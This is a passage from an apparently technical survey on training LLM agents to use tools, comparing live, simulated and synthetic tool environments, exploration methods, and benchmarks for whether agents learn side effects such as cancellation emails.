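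| EnvRL, by Wang and colleagues | Text of the next response | Weak on ALFWorld, better on WebShop |
| Role-Agent, by Wang and colleagues | Text of the next few responses | Indirect: success fell without the bonus |
| State2State, by Lei and colleagues | Nothing; the agent tries to reach a given text | None, since it doesn't train prediction |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Text of the next response | Suggestive: accuracy and success rose together |
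| WM-PPO, by Gao and colleagues | Text of the next response, in a separate model | Direct: a better predictor led the same agent to better choices |

Only SPA trains on the state itself, and a Sokoban board is fully visible, so even there the response and the effect are the same. None of these experiments tests whether prediction training can teach an agent an effect that the response omits.

WM-PPO's critic learned about one consequence that the next response didn't show. A ScienceWorld task requires the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then put it in a box. If the agent focuses on the air, the game continues as normal, but the task has become impossible because air can't go in the box. The critics in three training runs estimated the chance of success after this move at 0.03 to 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 after walking to the hallway. Real attempts confirmed that the hallway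 was the better move, with 19 of 24 succeeding after it and none of 24 succeeding after focusing on the air. But the critics could learn this only because the agent eventually lost its reward as a result of the mistake. If the grader ignores the emails that "cancel" sends, those emails affect neither the predicted response nor the critic's estimate.

Developers could avoid this problem in a sandbox, where they can read the mailbox even if the agent doesn't. As in SPA, they could have the agent write down what it expects to change before each call, then replace its prediction with the sandbox's record of what did change, including the twelve sent messages. The agent would then learn to predict the call's effects rather than the tool's reply. SPA's results suggest that the record would have to be accurate, since training the model on its own guesses made it perform worse than no such training.

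## Can a language model stand in for the real tool during training?

A sandbox can record what a call changed because the call runs on real software. With a simulated tool, a language model reads the agent's call and writes a plausible response without running any software, so anything the agent learns about the tool's effects comes from that model.

Developers simulate tools partly because reinforcement learning needs so many calls. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 15,096 tool-use tasks, attempting each task 16 times in each of two passes. At the trained agents' average of 13.4 interactions per attempt, that is more than six million exchanges with tools and users. Few live services would allow this much use. In *BehaviorPilot*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) name paid access, request limits and unavailable tools as the main obstacles to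 training on live services.

Some live tools are also much easier to access than others. Anyone can call a public weather service, but a tool that changes records usually requires an account, authentication or a private installation. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, classified the tools in three public training datasets and found that more than 75% only look things up. Simulation doesn't automatically correct this imbalance. Language models invented the tools in two of the three datasets, and most of those tools only look things up too.

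Finally, live calls have real effects. If an agent attempts to cancel a meeting sixteen times during training, the attendees could receive sixteen messages. Safety testers simulate tools for the same reason. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points to ToolEmu, a sandbox in which a language model simulates the tools so that testers can look for risky behaviour without running the real ones.

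Developers who want to avoid live services can also write a program that imitates the tool and give it a database to act on.

| Source of the response | What a call changes | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | The real state, including other people's inboxes | Fees, rate limits and outages; some effects can't be undone between attempts |
| Simulated tool | Nothing; the model has to keep track of what it has said | Invented or inconsistent responses |
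| Synthetic program | A database that developers can inspect and reset | Somebody has to write it, and it may leave out effects of the real tool |

### How Simia simulates an environment

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, use simulated tools for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their system, Simia, produces its fine-tuning data in four steps:

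1. A model checks a small set of seed rollouts, recorded in real environments, and discards any that are incomplete, illogical or badly formatted.
2. A prompt combines one seed rollout with the tools' specifications, the rules the agent must follow and the expected format.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini, two OpenAI models, writes a complete new rollout, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tools' responses.
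4. A program repairs malformed arguments and throws out rollouts that call tools that don't exist.

Li and colleagues turned about 5,000 airline and retail rollouts into 90,000 this way, and 76 office rollouts into 30,000. The last step checks only structure, and Simia never checks whether a response matches what the real tool would have returned.

During reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own calls and o4-mini simulates the tools' responses one at a time. Its prompt contains the tools' specifications, a reference rollout and the history so far. When the agent finishes, o4-mini decides whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

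In one example, an agent looks up a customer named Nina Cho. The reference rollout contains no such lookup, so the simulator uses the details in her reservation and notes in its reasoning that "other fields can be filled with plausible data." It returns a full profile, including an email address, a street address and a date of birth. Made-up details are mostly harmless in a lookup, because the agent can do its task with any customer whose details are consistent. But the simulator would produce the effects of a "cancel" call in the same way, by generating something plausible.

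Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with simulated tools and with real ones on OfficeBench, where agents work across applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that use one application, then tested it on tasks that use two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
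| Fine-tuning on simulated rollouts | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent learned better from the simulation than from the real environment, and Li and colleagues think this is because the simulation's error messages were more helpful. When a call failed, the real environment returned a short, fixed message. The simulator's message described the problem, for example that a proposed event overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its mistake. The simulation may therefore have helped because its error messages were unlike those of the real tools.

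This comparison covers one model on one benchmark. Because o4-mini also decided the reward in simulation, some of the difference could come from the grading. The simulator's prompt for OfficeBench included the data each task works on, although Li and colleagues present Simia as a way to simulate environments without such data. Training in simulation might have worked less well if the simulator had needed to invent that data, such as the contents of a calendar.

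On τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks, fine-tuning on simulated rollouts raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average from 23.8% to 49.3%, and simulated reinforcement learning raised it to 51.0%. Fine-tuning on the seed rollouts alone gave 35.7%. Most of these large gains come from fine-tuning, which masks the tools' responses. The model learned to reproduce the actions that GPT-5 and o4-mini had written for the agent, so its score is weak evidence of whether the simulated responses were accurate. With equal amounts of data, training on GPT-5's rollouts gave 40.2% on the retail tasks, compared with 28.7% for o4-mini's. This may be because GPT-5 is a better simulator, or only because it is a better agent to imitate.

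### When the same call gets different answers

A program normally gives the same response to the same call in the same state, but a language model may not. Suppose an agent tries to cancel the same meeting in eight rollouts of one task, and the simulator accepts the call in five and returns a permission error in three. If the task succeeds only when the call is accepted, training will reinforce "cancel" in five rollouts and discourage it in three, although the agent did the same thing in all eight. Lyu and colleagues point out that such updates can have opposite signs, which makes training unstable.

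Their solution is to keep a list of earlier calls and responses for each task,

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(u_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}, \qquad u_i = (\text{tool}_i, \text{args}_i),$$

where $u_i$ is a call and $y_i$ is the response the simulator gave. When the agent makes a call, the simulator looks for an entry that means the same thing. If it finds one, it gives a consistent reply. Otherwise it writes a new response and adds it to the list. All attempts at a task share its list, which stays short because each task has its own set of about four tools. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each could produce at most 160 entries, and the average after training was 30. The whole list therefore fits in the simulator's prompt, and the model can find a match and write its reply in one step.

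However, the list records only the tool and its arguments, not the state. This suits tools that always give the same output for the same input. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, an agent assembles a newsletter for an elderly person, using tools that transcribe a voice message, find a quotation, describe a photograph and format the text. Each of these tools computes or looks up something, and its output should depend only on its input.

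A calendar is different because the agent can change it. An agent that lists Thursday's events, cancels one and lists them again should get a shorter list the second time. If the simulator followed the mapping strictly, it would return the original list, and the agent would see no sign that the cancellation had worked. A response written after a cancellation in one rollout could also appear in another where the agent hadn't cancelled anything. The simulator is a language model that also receives the agent's request, so it may sometimes avoid this mistake, but the mapping pushes it towards the wrong answer for tools that change something. Lyu and colleagues didn't test training without the mapping, so its benefit is also unmeasured.

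In CM2, Zhang and colleagues start from a public set of conversations involving more than 5,000 tools. If the agent's call has exactly the same tool name and arguments as a call in the original conversation, the simulator replays the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model writes a response, using calls and responses from the same conversation as examples. A language model also wrote the original conversations, so replaying them makes the responses more consistent but no more accurate.

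In CM2, a judge model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what the agent should do in each turn, and its answers determine the reward. Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding individual steps, whole turns and whole rollouts. Rewarding individual steps made agents learn fastest at first, but their training also collapsed earliest. Rewarding whole rollouts made training slower and more stable. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise from the simulator and the judge, which averages out over a long rollout. If they are right, simulated tools make it harder to teach an agent which particular call had a good effect.

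With whole-rollout rewards, CM2 outperformed fine-tuning on the same data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with CM2 scored 26.8% on τ²-Bench, while the fine-tuned version scored 18.4%. On the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a function-calling test, the scores were 36.5% and 26.8%.

### How often simulators get the effects right

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether simulated responses are correct, which none of the results above do. The researchers had an agent make tool calls in synthetic programs that imitate services such as equipment rental or fund management. For each call, they saved the program's response and its complete state before and after, so the true next state comes from running the tool's code.

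A model taking the test receives the state before the call, the call and the tool's code. It must write the tool's response and list every change to the state. Simia's simulator gets much less information, usually neither the code nor the full state. Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 calls from 167 environments.

When a call changed nothing, the models correctly reported no change at least 99% of the time. When a call did change the state, they got the new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. Letting the models reason first barely helped, with results between 19% and 25%. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the call changed:

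| Changes made by the call | Share of new states predicted correctly, across the seven models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 5 | 0–4% |

The difficulty also depends on how regular the changes are. Models did better on some calls that made ten or more changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, because all the changes followed one pattern.

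Models missed additions more often than any other kind of change. In failures where a call with three or more changes should have created something new, the models left out the new item 68% to 79% of the time. For example, returning rented equipment updates four fields and adds an entry to a log. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right and included the log entry, but gave it the wrong identifier. The other models that Liu and colleagues describe omitted the entry. A log entry that nobody asked for is a typical side effect, so simulators seem to be weakest at the effects that agents most need to learn about.

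A prediction counts as wrong if any field is wrong, and some fields can't be predicted, such as a timestamp taken from the computer's clock. But these fields explain only part of the failures. Among calls with three or more changes, between 23% and 28% of the failures in the six models analysed involved such a field. Even if all of those failures were counted as correct, each model would still have been wrong on more than half of these calls.

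The models also invented rules. One call submitted three wildlife observations, which the program accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for having invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is valid. Rules against duplicates and impossible coordinates are common in software, but this tool's code contained no rule that would have rejected these observations. The models apparently relied on what such tools usually do, even though they had been given the code.

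An agent often couldn't notice these errors, because the response can be right even when the state is wrong. On calls that made five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right response 90% of the time but the right state only 2% of the time. In a long simulated rollout, the agent would read a correct confirmation and discover the missing change several calls later, if at all.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for simulation. It got about 27% of the state-changing calls right, slightly more than the best of the seven much larger models. Specialized training can therefore make a simulator cheaper to run, but this one still got nearly three-quarters of those calls wrong. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may do better.

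### Programs with a real state

Synthetic programs avoid inconsistency because code carries out each call and a database stores the result. Writing enough of them is difficult, so researchers now have language models write them once, before training begins.

In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with more than 30,000 tool descriptions. They grouped tools with similar parameters into more than 1,000 domains, generated a database structure for each domain, and turned each tool into Python code that reads or writes the database. To create a task, they followed a chain of related tools, ran the calls and saved the final state of the database. An agent then attempted the task with a simulated user. If the task involved writes, they kept the rollout only if the agent left the database in the saved state. If it involved only reads,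 the agent's calls had to match the original ones exactly.

Fang and colleagues trained their AgentScaler models by supervised fine-tuning on these rollouts. On τ²-Bench, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 58.8% to 70.2% on retail tasks and from 26.3% to 55.3% on telecom tasks. They haven't yet used the environments for reinforcement learning, although they note that the environments' stable, fast responses would suit it.

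These programs run reliably, but they still depend on a language model's assumptions about each tool. AgentScaler builds its databases from the tools' parameters. The parameters of "cancel" are an event and a comment, so the resulting database might well have a table of events but no mailboxes. In that case the program couldn't send the attendees anything, and every cancellation would wrongly teach the agent that attendees aren't notified. Fang and colleagues found that their code for τ-bench's domains closely resembled the official version. That is encouraging, but the official code is public, so the model may have been trained on it.

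Shi and colleagues started from real code instead. They collected 1,174 public repositories of Model Context Protocol servers, containing 14,395 tools, and had a language model rewrite each tool as a Python function that runs without the original service. The model also wrote tests for each function. If a function failed, the model could simplify its internal logic, as long as the inputs and outputs kept the same form. They dropped any tool that kept failing and any environment that was too small or too simple.

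The final set has 9,488 tools, about two thirds of the original number, and 4,157 of them were simplified. The approach therefore loses some tools and some detail. The simplified tools' average difficulty fell from 3.1 to 2.3 on a five-point scale. Experts examined 100 of them and found that 94% preserved the original tool's core functionality and all preserved its inputs and outputs. But side effects are often part of a tool's internal logic, not its core function. A version of "cancel" that removes the event and returns the right code but sends no emails could pass such an audit. It could also pass the tests, because the same model that misunderstood the tool would have written them.

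This effort seems to produce better training data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on either 7,000 of their rollouts or 7,000 from Nemotron, a dataset with simulated responses. The model scored 46.5% on τ²-Bench's retail tasks when trained on their data and 25.4% when trained on Nemotron, but 15.8% on telecom tasks in both cases. Their training tasks were also longer and more interdependent, averaging 5.5 calls compared with Nemotron's 2.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running the tools. In another experiment, the model learned more from rollouts that included write tools than from rollouts that only looked things up.

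Simulating tools with a language model takes compute throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained CM2 for 680 hours on 64 GPUs, with a 30-billion-parameter model writing responses and judging every step. A tool that runs as a program needs a language model only while somebody is building it.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent trained on simulated tools may learn the simulator's mistakes. Training normally masks the tools' responses, so the agent doesn't learn to reproduce them, but it does learn which actions succeed in the simulation. If the simulator rejects valid latitudes, the agent may learn to alter correct coordinates until the call goes through. If simulated cancellations never notify anybody, the agent gains nothing by checking the guest list before it cancels an event. The risk would be greater if developers also trained the agent to predict simulated responses.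 That is a reason to train prediction on recorded interactions instead, as the Qwen team did for *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

Yet agents trained on simulated tools improve on tests such as τ²-Bench and BFCL, where real code runs the calls and the grader checks the resulting state. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest why this training works even if simulators get most state changes wrong. Their agents receive deliberately vague instructions and have to ask a simulated user for the missing details. The table compares this training with two simpler versions, using the same 8-billion-parameter model.

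| Training data | τ²-Bench, airline | τ²-Bench, telecom | τ²-Bench, retail | BFCL, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| The same, plus simulated tools with full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| The same, plus simulated tools with vague instructions | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Practice with simulated tools helped when the agent also had to find out what the user wanted, but it added almost nothing when the instructions were complete. Finding out what a user wants is a valuable skill, but an agent can learn it even if every simulated tool behaves wrongly.

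Two other results support this explanation. Lyu and colleagues replaced their 30-billion-parameter simulator with a 235-billion-parameter one, and the agents did no better. They conclude that simulating tools is easy and doesn't need a strong model. EnvSimBench makes that hard to believe, at least for tools that change state. More likely, Lyu and colleagues' agents weren't learning anything that depended on the simulator reproducing the tools' effects accurately.

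Zhang and colleagues trained a model with simulated versions of τ²-Bench's airline and retail tools. Its score rose by 3 points on airline tasks, 10.5 on retail tasks and 14.6 on telecom tasks, even though the training included no telecom tools. The model can't have learned what the telecom tools do from simulated airline and retail tools, so it must have learned something more general.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of tool-using agents shows no clear advantage for either language models or synthetic programs as the source of tool responses during training. Across three benchmarks, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 27.8. EnvACE, which learns from responses written by a language model, averaged 32.8, and EnvScaler, which learns from synthetic programs, averaged 33.0. Huang and colleagues' own system also uses synthetic programs and averaged 40.6, but it differs in its choice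 of tasks too. Relying on one benchmark can be misleading. Simulator-8B, apparently trained on simulated responses, averaged 38.5 on τ²-Bench, compared with 30.0 for the untrained model, but scored only 5.3 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the untrained model scored 41.9.

So a language model can stand in for a tool when teaching an agent to ask questions, write valid calls and keep going after an error. It is a poor substitute for teaching what a particular tool changes, especially when the change is a side effect. The benchmark gains don't rule out agents learning the simulator's mistakes, because none of these experiments trained an agent on a tool with known errors in its simulated effects and then gave it the real tool. Such an agent would have to discover the difference by using the real tool.

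## Can an agent learn an unfamiliar tool by trying it out?

In ordinary training, an agent makes the calls that seem likely to finish its task, so it learns about a tool's other effects only by accident. An exploring agent makes calls to find out what they do. A person learning a new calendar program might do the same by inviting their own second account to a fake meeting, cancelling the meeting and checking what that account receives.

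Research on this approach goes back to *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which proposed "simulated trial and error". The model generates a situation in which someone might need a tool, makes a real call to it, and learns from the result, with a memory of earlier attempts. At the time, GPT-4 and open models fine-tuned for tool use got 30% to 60% of calls right. The method gave a small open model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, a boost of 46.7%, enough to overtake GPT-4.

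Wang and colleagues used the results of exploration both as examples in the model's prompt and as data for fine-tuning. Later methods either keep the lessons as notes or train them into the model's weights. People can read a note, correct it and give it to a different model, but the agent has to find the note and follow it. A lesson in the weights is always available but much harder to inspect or change.

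### The exploration loop

ZhuLong, an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software, shows how exploration works. This software has many functions that are poorly documented and rarely appear in public text, so a model can't have learned much about them in pretraining. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ZhuLong*, describe an explorer that works through the functions one at a time before the agent does any tasks:

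1. It reads the function's documentation and looks for gaps, such as a missing range for a number or an unexplained error.
2. It writes a short script to test one gap, for example by passing an empty list or a negative number.
3. It runs the script in a sandbox and records the output, error or changed state.
4. It revises its description of the function, then chooses another test or stops.

The explorer adds what it learned to the documentation, which the agent can consult during later tasks. In a follow-up by the same team, *Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the explorer stops when it is confident enough, when a round of tests reveals no new constraint, or when the budget for that function runs out.

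An agent can learn things by testing a tool that it couldn't learn by watching an expert use it. In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) had language models write documentation from examples of expert calls. The models sometimes described optional time-limit arguments as required, and did so more often when they had more examples. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models took these arguments to be compulsory because the experts used them so often. Calling the tool once without the time limit would have shown that it was optional.

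What a test can teach also depends on what the explorer reads before and after the call. Suppose the documentation for "cancel" mentions only that it removes a meeting. In a sandbox, the explorer creates a meeting, invites a test account, and calls "cancel" twice. It might find this:

| What the explorer reads | Before | After one call | After two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings in the organizer's calendar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
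| Meetings in the Deleted Items folder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancellation messages in the test account's inbox | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that checked only the calendar would conclude that "cancel" removes a meeting and is safe to repeat. If it also checked the inbox, it would see that each call also sends a message. To check that the calls caused the messages, the agent could wait just as long without making a call and see whether any arrive.

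Reading the state can also reveal that a call did nothing. In one of ZhuLong's tasks, the agent had to delete some shapes from a chip design. It first called a function to select the shapes, passing them as an ordinary Python list. The call appeared to succeed, but the software required a different type of list and never properly registered the selection. The next call then failed with the message "Failed to delete the selected figures." The agent ran its code five more times and changed only its test code, because the error pointed to the deletion and not the selection. If the software lets scripts read the current selection, checking it before and after the first call would have exposed the problem.

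### When an agent's own notes mislead it

Patel and colleagues tested whether an agent's experience could make up for missing documentation. The agent, OpenAI's o3-mini, started with five expert calls for each function and attempted a set of training tasks. The researchers recorded every call and its reply. A judge, also o3-mini, then critiqued each call, including whether its arguments were right and whether it came at the right point in the task. The table shows success on new tasks in WorkBench, a simulated office, and in τ-Bench's online shop.

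| What the agent receives | WorkBench | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calls | 44.1% | 47.0% |
| Expert calls and its own critiqued calls | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| Documentation written from the expert calls | 30.1% | 9.0% |
| The same documentation and guidelines drawn from its own calls | 42.5% | 10.0% |
| The original documentation | 33.3% | 78.0% |

The guidelines helped on the office tasks. When a user asked to delete a customer called Kerry Moore, an agent with only the generated documentation used her name as the identifier. The guidelines included an instruction to look up the identifier first, a precondition the agent had learned from its own failures. However, the agent did slightly better with just the expert calls, and adding its own calls to them helped very little. Patel and colleagues attribute the expert calls' advantage partly to the test tasks closely resembling the training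 tasks.

In the shop, the agent learned something false from exploring. Half of the shop's 14 functions take an order number, which must begin with "#". Without the symbol, the tool returns "Order not found", which suggests that the order doesn't exist. The judge marked some correct calls as wrong, and in two of the three trials the guidelines included an instruction to remove the symbol. When the researchers wrote the correct rule into the guidelines by hand, success rose from 10% to 49%.

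The agent explored poorly because it was trying to complete tasks rather than test hypotheses. Looking up the same order with and without the symbol would have revealed the rule. But the result shows that an agent can form a confident false belief from a misleading error message and, by recording it in its notes, bring it into every later task.

### How much probing helps

ZhuLong's explorer does run controlled tests, but its notes had only a modest effect on success. On 158 scripting tasks, the agent succeeded 75.3% of the time without the notes and 78.5% with them, a difference of five tasks that could be chance. The notes had a larger effect on how the agent worked. With them, it averaged 24.1 tool calls per attempt, down from 30.9. It ran code 27% less often and read documentation 9% more often, presumably because the explorer had already done some of the experiments.

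The follow-up is stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues tested a similar agent five times on each of 449 tasks, in three scripting languages and four commercial programs. The notes raised success from 72.9% to 76.5%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1), and cut the average time per task by 24%.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much the agent could see after running its code, while keeping the documentation, notes and ability to run code the same.

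| What the agent sees after running code | Success | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 16.6 |
| Only whether the code passed or failed | 71.9% | 43.2 |
| Full output, errors and the state it queried | 76.5% | 25.6 |

When the agent saw only a pass or fail, it made many more calls and learned less from them. The same should hold for exploration, because an agent learns little from a failed test if it can't tell why the test failed. Programs differ greatly in how well they explain errors. In the language PyAether, 88.6% of error logs included a line number, compared with 0.2% in the language SKILL. In SKILL, attempts that ran out of time had run code a median of 23 times, compared with 4 for successful attempts.

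How much running code helps depends on the agent. In the first study, taking away the sandbox lowered success on the 158 PyAether tasks by 41.2 points. In the follow-up, which used a stronger model and a somewhat different set-up, taking it away lowered success on the same benchmark by 11.4 points. The stronger model could do most of these tasks from the documentation and the explorer's notes.

Neither study shows which notes were useful. The explorer records argument limits, return values, errors and side effects, but the success rate measures only their combined effect. A note about the right type of list could raise the success rate as much as a note about an unexpected change to the design. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that passing a task confirms only the effects that its tests check.

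### Training the explorer

The explorer itself can be trained. *SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the mentor, to find the weaknesses of another, the executor, whose weights stay fixed. The mentor explores an environment and writes test tasks. The executor and a stronger model both attempt them, and the mentor's reward is the stronger model's lead in score. For the task with the largest gap, the mentor writes candidate notes on how to avoid the failure, and the executor retries the task with each note. SkillMentor keeps a note only if it raises the executor's score by more than half of the maximum score. These notes cover problems such as unmet preconditions, for example forgetting to log in before using an app.

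With these notes, the executor Qwen3.5-9B improved from 30.0% to 41.0% on AppWorld and from 47.8% to 68.2% on the function-calling test BFCL. With notes from the same 4-billion-parameter mentor without training, it scored only 34.0% and 55.4%, so a model can learn to explore more usefully. With notes from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also not trained as a mentor, it scored 37.9% and 63.5%.

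The lessons are stored in the mentor's notes rather than in the executor. When Bao and colleagues gave the 9-billion-parameter executor notes the mentor had written for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it scored 41.3% on AppWorld, about the same as with notes written for it. Notes for the larger executor helped the smaller one much less, probably because the larger executor makes fewer mistakes for the mentor to find.

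### Turning exploration into training data

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, uses exploration to create tasks for reinforcement learning. A model first gets a short profile of the environment, which lists the things in it and what an agent can do with them. The model tries a wide range of actions, then explores the promising ones in more depth. A language model turns the record into tasks with reference solutions, and AgentEvolver runs each solution to check that it works. Because the tasks are created after the exploration, they can require calls that the agent wouldn't have known to make.

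AgentEvolver can also move lessons from notes into weights. In some rollouts, the agent's prompt contains notes from earlier attempts. Before updating the weights, AgentEvolver removes the notes from the prompt but keeps the agent's actions. Suppose a note explains that order numbers need a "#", and the agent succeeds by following it. Training then reinforces adding the symbol when the prompt doesn't mention it. The agent learns to add the symbol, but it doesn't have to learn what would happen if it left the symbol out.

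*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns exploration into examples for supervised fine-tuning. The explorer starts with tools that show what is in the environment, then also gets those that do the main work, and finally the rest, with priority for tools it has seldom used. A model looks at what the explorer achieved and writes a request for that result. The system restores the original state, and an agent carries out the request with hints from the exploration. Yuan and colleagues keep the agent's rollout if it reaches the same final state as the explorer's, ignoring details such as timestamps. For lookup tasks, they keep it if its answer matches what the explorer found. They remove the hints before training.

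This produced 13,824 examples using 350 tools. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on them raised its score from 52.4 to 78.9 on τ²-Bench, from 30.4 to 57.4 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and from 16.9 to 28.1 on MCP-Atlas. However, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generated the rollouts, so some of the gain probably comes from imitating that model. Yuan and colleagues also didn't compare gradually widening the set of tools with offering them all at once.

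When an exploration ends in a failed call, Davinci-Tool keeps only the part up to the last successful call. This makes the demonstrations cleaner but removes much of the evidence about preconditions and errors, which the early-experience training by Zhang and colleagues deliberately collects.

### Penalizing repeated observations

Agents can also be pushed to explore during reinforcement learning itself. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract a small penalty whenever an action produces text that the agent has already seen in the same rollout:

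$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_t^{\text{task}} - \gamma & \text{if } o_{t+1} \in \{o_1, \dots, o_t\} \\ r_t^{\text{task}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward, $o_{t+1}$ is the new observation, and $\gamma$ is one fortieth of the reward for success. A penalty of one tenth made training unstable, and a penalty of one hundredth had no clear effect.

The household game ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every action whose preconditions don't hold. The first such failure in a rollout is therefore not penalized, but each later one incurs the penalty, even if the agent tries a different impossible action. An agent can avoid the penalty by learning which actions are possible.

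Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with and without the penalty.

| Measure, in familiar rooms | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Actions whose preconditions held | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Failures after the first, per rollout | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Failures followed by a possible action | 47.2% | 59.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |

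The share of actions whose preconditions held rose by about as much in unfamiliar rooms, from 67.8% to 81.9%. Unlike a success rate, this share directly measures behaviour that depends on one part of tool semantics, an action's preconditions. Dupty and colleagues' figures imply that first attempts at an impossible action also fell, from about 12% of all actions to 8%, so the agent did more than stop repeating failed actions.

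This result has three limitations. The prompt lists the possible actions at every step, so the agent may have learned to consult the list rather than work out the preconditions. The penalized agent's advantage in meeting preconditions also disappears with enough training. After the full 300 steps, 97.4% of its actions met their preconditions in familiar rooms, compared with 98.0% for an agent trained with a different algorithm and no penalty. The penalized agent still completed more tasks, mainly because it searched more places and wasted fewer steps. Finally, the main comparison used only one training run for each version.

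The penalty would work less well with tools that give the same reply to different calls. An agent that cancels two meetings gets "202 Accepted" twice, so the penalty would apply to the second cancellation even if it was part of the task. The penalty could also apply when an agent checks an inbox after a call and finds it unchanged, although this is how an explorer learns that the call sent nothing.

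### What exploration misses

An agent trying out a tool can record only the effects it looks for. A complete comparison of the sandbox's state before and after each call would show it every effect inside the sandbox. It would still miss effects on outside systems, because the sandbox is designed to prevent them.

Delayed effects are also easy to miss. If a calendar sends its notifications hourly, an explorer that checks the inbox immediately will wrongly note that cancelling an event sends no notification. Even a short delay makes feedback less useful. Liu and colleagues' agent had a success rate of 82.5% on PyAether tasks when it saw each result immediately, but 73.0% when it saw the previous run's results instead of the latest ones.

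Destructive calls are safe to try only where someone can restore the state afterwards. Davinci-Tool resets its environments between attempts, but few live services can reverse a payment or unsend an email. In the follow-up to ZhuLong, human experts remove destructive operations from the explorer's scripts. This is prudent, but it means the explorer learns least about the calls where a mistake would do the most harm. Test accounts can help on a live service, as long as the tool works the same way for them as for real accounts.

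Finally, a tool can change after the explorer has finished, and Liu and colleagues point out that this can make their notes outdated. SkillMentor deletes a note if fewer than 5% of the tasks that use it succeed. This removes notes that make the agent fail, but it would keep a note that wrongly describes "cancel" as silent, because the agent can still cancel meetings and pass. Developers could instead save each test with its result and rerun the tests whenever the tool is updated. If the lesson is in the weights, the same tests could reveal that it is out of date, but correcting it would take more training or a note in the prompt that overrides it.

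## Does what agents learn carry over to tools they were not trained on?

No training set contains every tool an agent will meet, because companies write their own tools and providers rename or replace old ones. Researchers therefore test agents on held-out tools, which never appeared in training. The CodeGym agents' gains on airline tasks show that planning can carry over to such tools, but they don't show whether agents also recognise the effects of an unfamiliar call.

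Testing an agent on held-out tools can also show what it learned from the familiar ones. Suppose training teaches an agent to ask the user before it calls "cancel". It may have learned that calls which reach other people need approval, or only that calls named "cancel" do. Its behavior in the office where it trained would be the same either way. If the tool gets a new name, or the agent moves to an online shop where it can spend the user's money, an agent that learned about the kind of effect should still ask, but one that learned only about the name may not.

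### An office for training and a shop for testing

EffectWorld, the simulated office and shop by Kovalenko and Redchych, makes this comparison possible. The office has 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. Each tool has a declared effect (pure, read, write or destructive), a flag for whether it is idempotent, and a "footprint" that lists what it reads and writes. The model normally sees the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, but not these declarations. Its prompt also gives five rules in plain words: ask before any irreversible action, avoid repeating any action that creates, sends or pays, read current data before changing it, ask for missing information, and call no tool when none is needed.

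The declarations allow a program to grade rollouts without a judge model. This verifier replays the agent's calls from the original state and passes the rollout only if:

- the final state and the agent's answer meet the task's requirements;
- nothing outside the goal has changed;
- the user approved a proposal before each destructive call;
- the agent didn't repeat a write that isn't idempotent;
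- the agent read whatever it changed before changing it.

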